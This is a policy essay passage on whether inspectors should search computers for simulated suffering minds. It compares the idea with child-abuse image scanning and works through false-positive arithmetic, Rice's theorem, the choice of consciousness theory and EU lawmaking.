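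Police often switch off a computer when they seize it. If it were running a simulation of a suffering person, this would stop the suffering but might also erase the victim. Bostrom and Shulman think an emulated person could survive an interruption, much as a patient survives a coma, and could also survive a move to another computer. An inspector might therefore pause the program, copy it to a safe machine and wake the victim there. This would be much faster than most child rescues, which can take months of detective work, so in this respect inspection looks more useful than scanning.

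Copying would make simulated victims harder to rescue. A stranger who downloads an old abuse picture violates the survivor's privacy again, but he doesn't create another abused child. Each running copy of a tormented mind would be another victim, and freeing one copy would not help the others.

Even a correct flag may point to an innocent person. In 2024, specialist prosecutors in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia declined to open about 2,300 investigations after deciding that the people reported to them had done nothing wrong. According to Wilde, somebody had hijacked their social media accounts and used them to post abuse material. The software had identified the pictures correctly, but a prosecutor still had to read each report before dropping it. Criminals already take over other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency, and could also run a digital mind on them.

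### Who would notice, and who would complain

Abelson and colleagues point out that most threats to children come from people they know, such as relatives, friends and classmates. The child therefore usually knows other people who might notice the abuse. Scanning adds to what teachers, doctors and neighbours report. Inspection, however, might be the only way to find a simulated mind on an offline home computer, because the computer sends nothing through a provider.

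Child abuse is also condemned almost everywhere, which isn't true of harm to digital minds. Survivors such as Amy and Jessica can sue companies, and groups such as the Heat Initiative campaign on their behalf. Even these advantages have not brought about general searches of phones or encrypted messages in Europe or America. A campaign for victims whose existence many people doubt would presumably find it harder. Caviola and Saad's participants expected public support for full civil rights for digital minds to remain limited for the first decade.

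That forecast could be too gloomy if digital minds can speak for themselves. An escaped brain emulation could tell the public what its owner did to it, which an abused toddler can't do. If it were a copy of a real woman's brain, her friends might recognise her from the way it talked. A few such witnesses could change public opinion faster than philosophical arguments would. Their testimony would do less to help strange or simple minds that can't describe their experiences in human language.

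### Ten million simulations

Suppose inspectors check 10 million simulations, of which 1,000 contain suffering. Their detector finds 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the others. The formula for rare crimes then gives:

- true flags: 1,000 × 0.9 = 900
- false flags: 9,999,000 × 0.01 = 99,990

Fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct. For half of them to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag only about one in 11,000 harmless simulations.

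A false-positive rate of 1% may be optimistic. Wilde reports rates of 5% to 7% for research classifiers that the North Rhine-Westphalian prosecutors' office tried on seized material. The developers had set them to miss as little abuse as possible, so a stricter setting would produce fewer false alarms but miss more abuse. At 5%, the inspectors would get about 500,000 false alarms.

Someone would also have to investigate the flags. The office's 13 prosecutors completed about 14,800 investigations in 2025, or roughly 1,140 each. At that pace, 100,890 flags would occupy 89 prosecutors for a year. This assumes that a flagged program takes no longer to investigate than an abuse case, even though prosecutors in abuse cases know what would confirm or refute their suspicion.

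The example also uses a hit rate and a false-positive rate that inspectors could never measure. They would need simulations known to contain suffering for the first, and simulations known to be free of it for the second. Even tax software is not certain to belong in the second group. Bostrom and Shulman observe that many theories of consciousness, taken literally, imply that extremely simple programs could be slightly conscious, though they add that those theories or readings may be wrong. Even if everyone agreed that tax software doesn't suffer, a detector that correctly ignored it might still wrongly flag a lifelike game character.

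If none of the 10 million simulations contained suffering, the same detector would still produce 100,000 flags, only 890 fewer than before. Unless the inspectors knew the false-positive rate to within about a hundredth of a percentage point, they couldn't tell from the total whether they had found 900 victims or none. The agency could repeat the scan for years, reporting about 100,000 suspicious programs each time, without learning whether it had helped anyone.

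### What Rice's theorem rules out

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved a theorem that seems to make matters worse. No general method can decide, for every program, whether what the program computes has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. For example, no method can correctly determine for every program whether it would ever print the number 7.

Strictly, Rice's theorem concerns the results a program produces. Two programs might produce the same results although only one contains a mind in pain, as with Bostrom and Shulman's digital actor. But a similar argument applies to whether a program will ever run a suffering mind, if any program can run one.

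A program can try one set of whole numbers after another until it finds a solution to an equation with several unknowns, and then run a mind known to suffer. The program will cause suffering if and only if the equation has a solution. An inspector with a perfect general method for telling whether a program will cause suffering could therefore find out whether any given equation of this kind has a solution. Mathematicians completed a proof in 1970 that no method can do this for all such equations, so no inspector can have a perfect general method.

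This limit still allows an inspector to reach the right answer about many particular programs and to answer "don't know" about the rest. Antivirus software has a similar limit and still catches viruses. An inspector can also record everything a program does between nine and ten o'clock, and no theorem prevents her from knowing exactly what it did in that hour. She can't be sure what it will do at eleven, which is a reason to keep watching or come back.

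The lack of a precise definition of suffering is a bigger obstacle than the theorem. Without one, an inspector couldn't tell whether a run involved any suffering, even with a complete record of it.

### The case for inspecting anyway

Supporters of inspection can accept all these error rates and still argue that inspection is worthwhile, because one machine could contain so much suffering. Suppose each of the 1,000 simulations contains one human-like mind that runs 1,000 times faster than a brain. The minds in the 900 simulations that inspectors find would otherwise experience a combined 2,500 years or so of suffering in a single day. Suppose also that each of the 99,990 falsely flagged owners loses a whole day to the investigation. Together they lose about 270 years, roughly a ninth of the time the minds would have spent suffering that day.

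The argument holds even if there is considerable doubt that these programs can suffer. Someone who saw only a one-in-five chance that they can would still expect the first day of inspection to prevent almost 500 years of suffering. If the programs would otherwise have run for months, a much smaller chance would be enough. On this view, it makes little sense to delay inspection until philosophers agree on whether programs can suffer.

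The harm might also happen entirely inside the machine. A society that never looked there would leave owners free to torture digital minds. People who care about privacy rarely think it should protect a man who keeps a prisoner in his cellar. If a digital mind can suffer as a person does, the same reasoning could apply to a man who torments one on his laptop.

An automated inspector might also intrude less than the searches people accept today. The police had to go through Mark's private life to clear him, whereas the forgetful inspector would have reported only that he had committed no crime. It might even suit people who must keep secrets for others, such as lawyers. According to Reuter, the German Bar Association wants any law on searching messages to protect lawyers' communications with their clients. A police officer who searches a lawyer's computer can't help seeing some of these communications,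 but a program could erase its record of them. The proofs for Apple's photo-matching system suggest that such an inspector is plausible.

### Who decides what counts as suffering

Apple's case also shows why such engineering may not be enough, since its critics mostly asked who would control the list. Apple's rule that two organisations must list an image independently makes sense because each can look at the picture and see whether it shows a child being abused. But if two organisations agreed that a program was suffering, it might only be because they believed the same theory of consciousness.

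The choice of theory would largely determine whose programs the inspectors flagged. Bostrom and Shulman reject integrated information theory, which judges consciousness by how strongly the parts of a physical system affect one another. They prefer something closer to global workspace theory, in which a mental state becomes conscious when its contents are available to the whole system. Leading supporters of integrated information theory hold that an ordinary digital computer has almost no consciousness, whatever program it runs. An inspector built on that theory would pass nearly every home computer, while one built on global workspace theory might flag thousands of AI assistants. Each government could choose the theory that suited it, and nobody could prove the choice wrong by testing it.

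The arithmetic in favour of inspection has the same weakness, because whoever chooses the assumed speed of the minds and the chance that they suffer can make almost any search look worthwhile. If the inspectors assumed that the minds ran a million times faster than a brain, even a tiny chance of suffering would justify daily visits to every home. Large possible harms are a good reason to investigate, but the people asking for the power to search would be choosing these numbers.

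The inspector would also need people to maintain it, and trusted insiders can break the rules that a system is supposed to enforce. Abelson and colleagues give the examples of Edward Snowden, who could leak thousands of secret American documents because he helped to run the NSA's security, and Nick Leeson, who could ruin Barings Bank because his bosses trusted the profits he reported. They recommend two old principles of computer security, that every program and user should have only the access they need and that no one person or component should control a critical action. Bostrom and Shulman's inspector has full access to the machine and works alone, so it would need considerable redesign to meet either principle.

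Elected politicians can limit the criteria, as the European Parliament did when it protected encrypted messages in July. But what companies may search for also depended partly on procedure. Birgit Sippel, who led Parliament's work on the interim regulation, told reporters that a clear majority had wanted to restrict scanning to known material and to targeted measures. tportal quotes her as saying that Parliament could secure only the protection for encryption because amendments required a higher number of votes.

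The Commission's 2022 proposal shows that lawmakers can also authorise a search without considering whether anyone can test it. Wilde notes that the proposal sets stricter conditions for more intrusive searches but applies the same one-sentence standard of reliability to all of them, including those whose error rates she thinks nobody can establish. She wants the law to treat known and new material separately, and to require a credible plan for validating a detector of new material before anyone uses it. A government that applied this rule to inspections for simulated suffering would have to say which programs it would test its inspectors on, and how it knew that those programs suffered.
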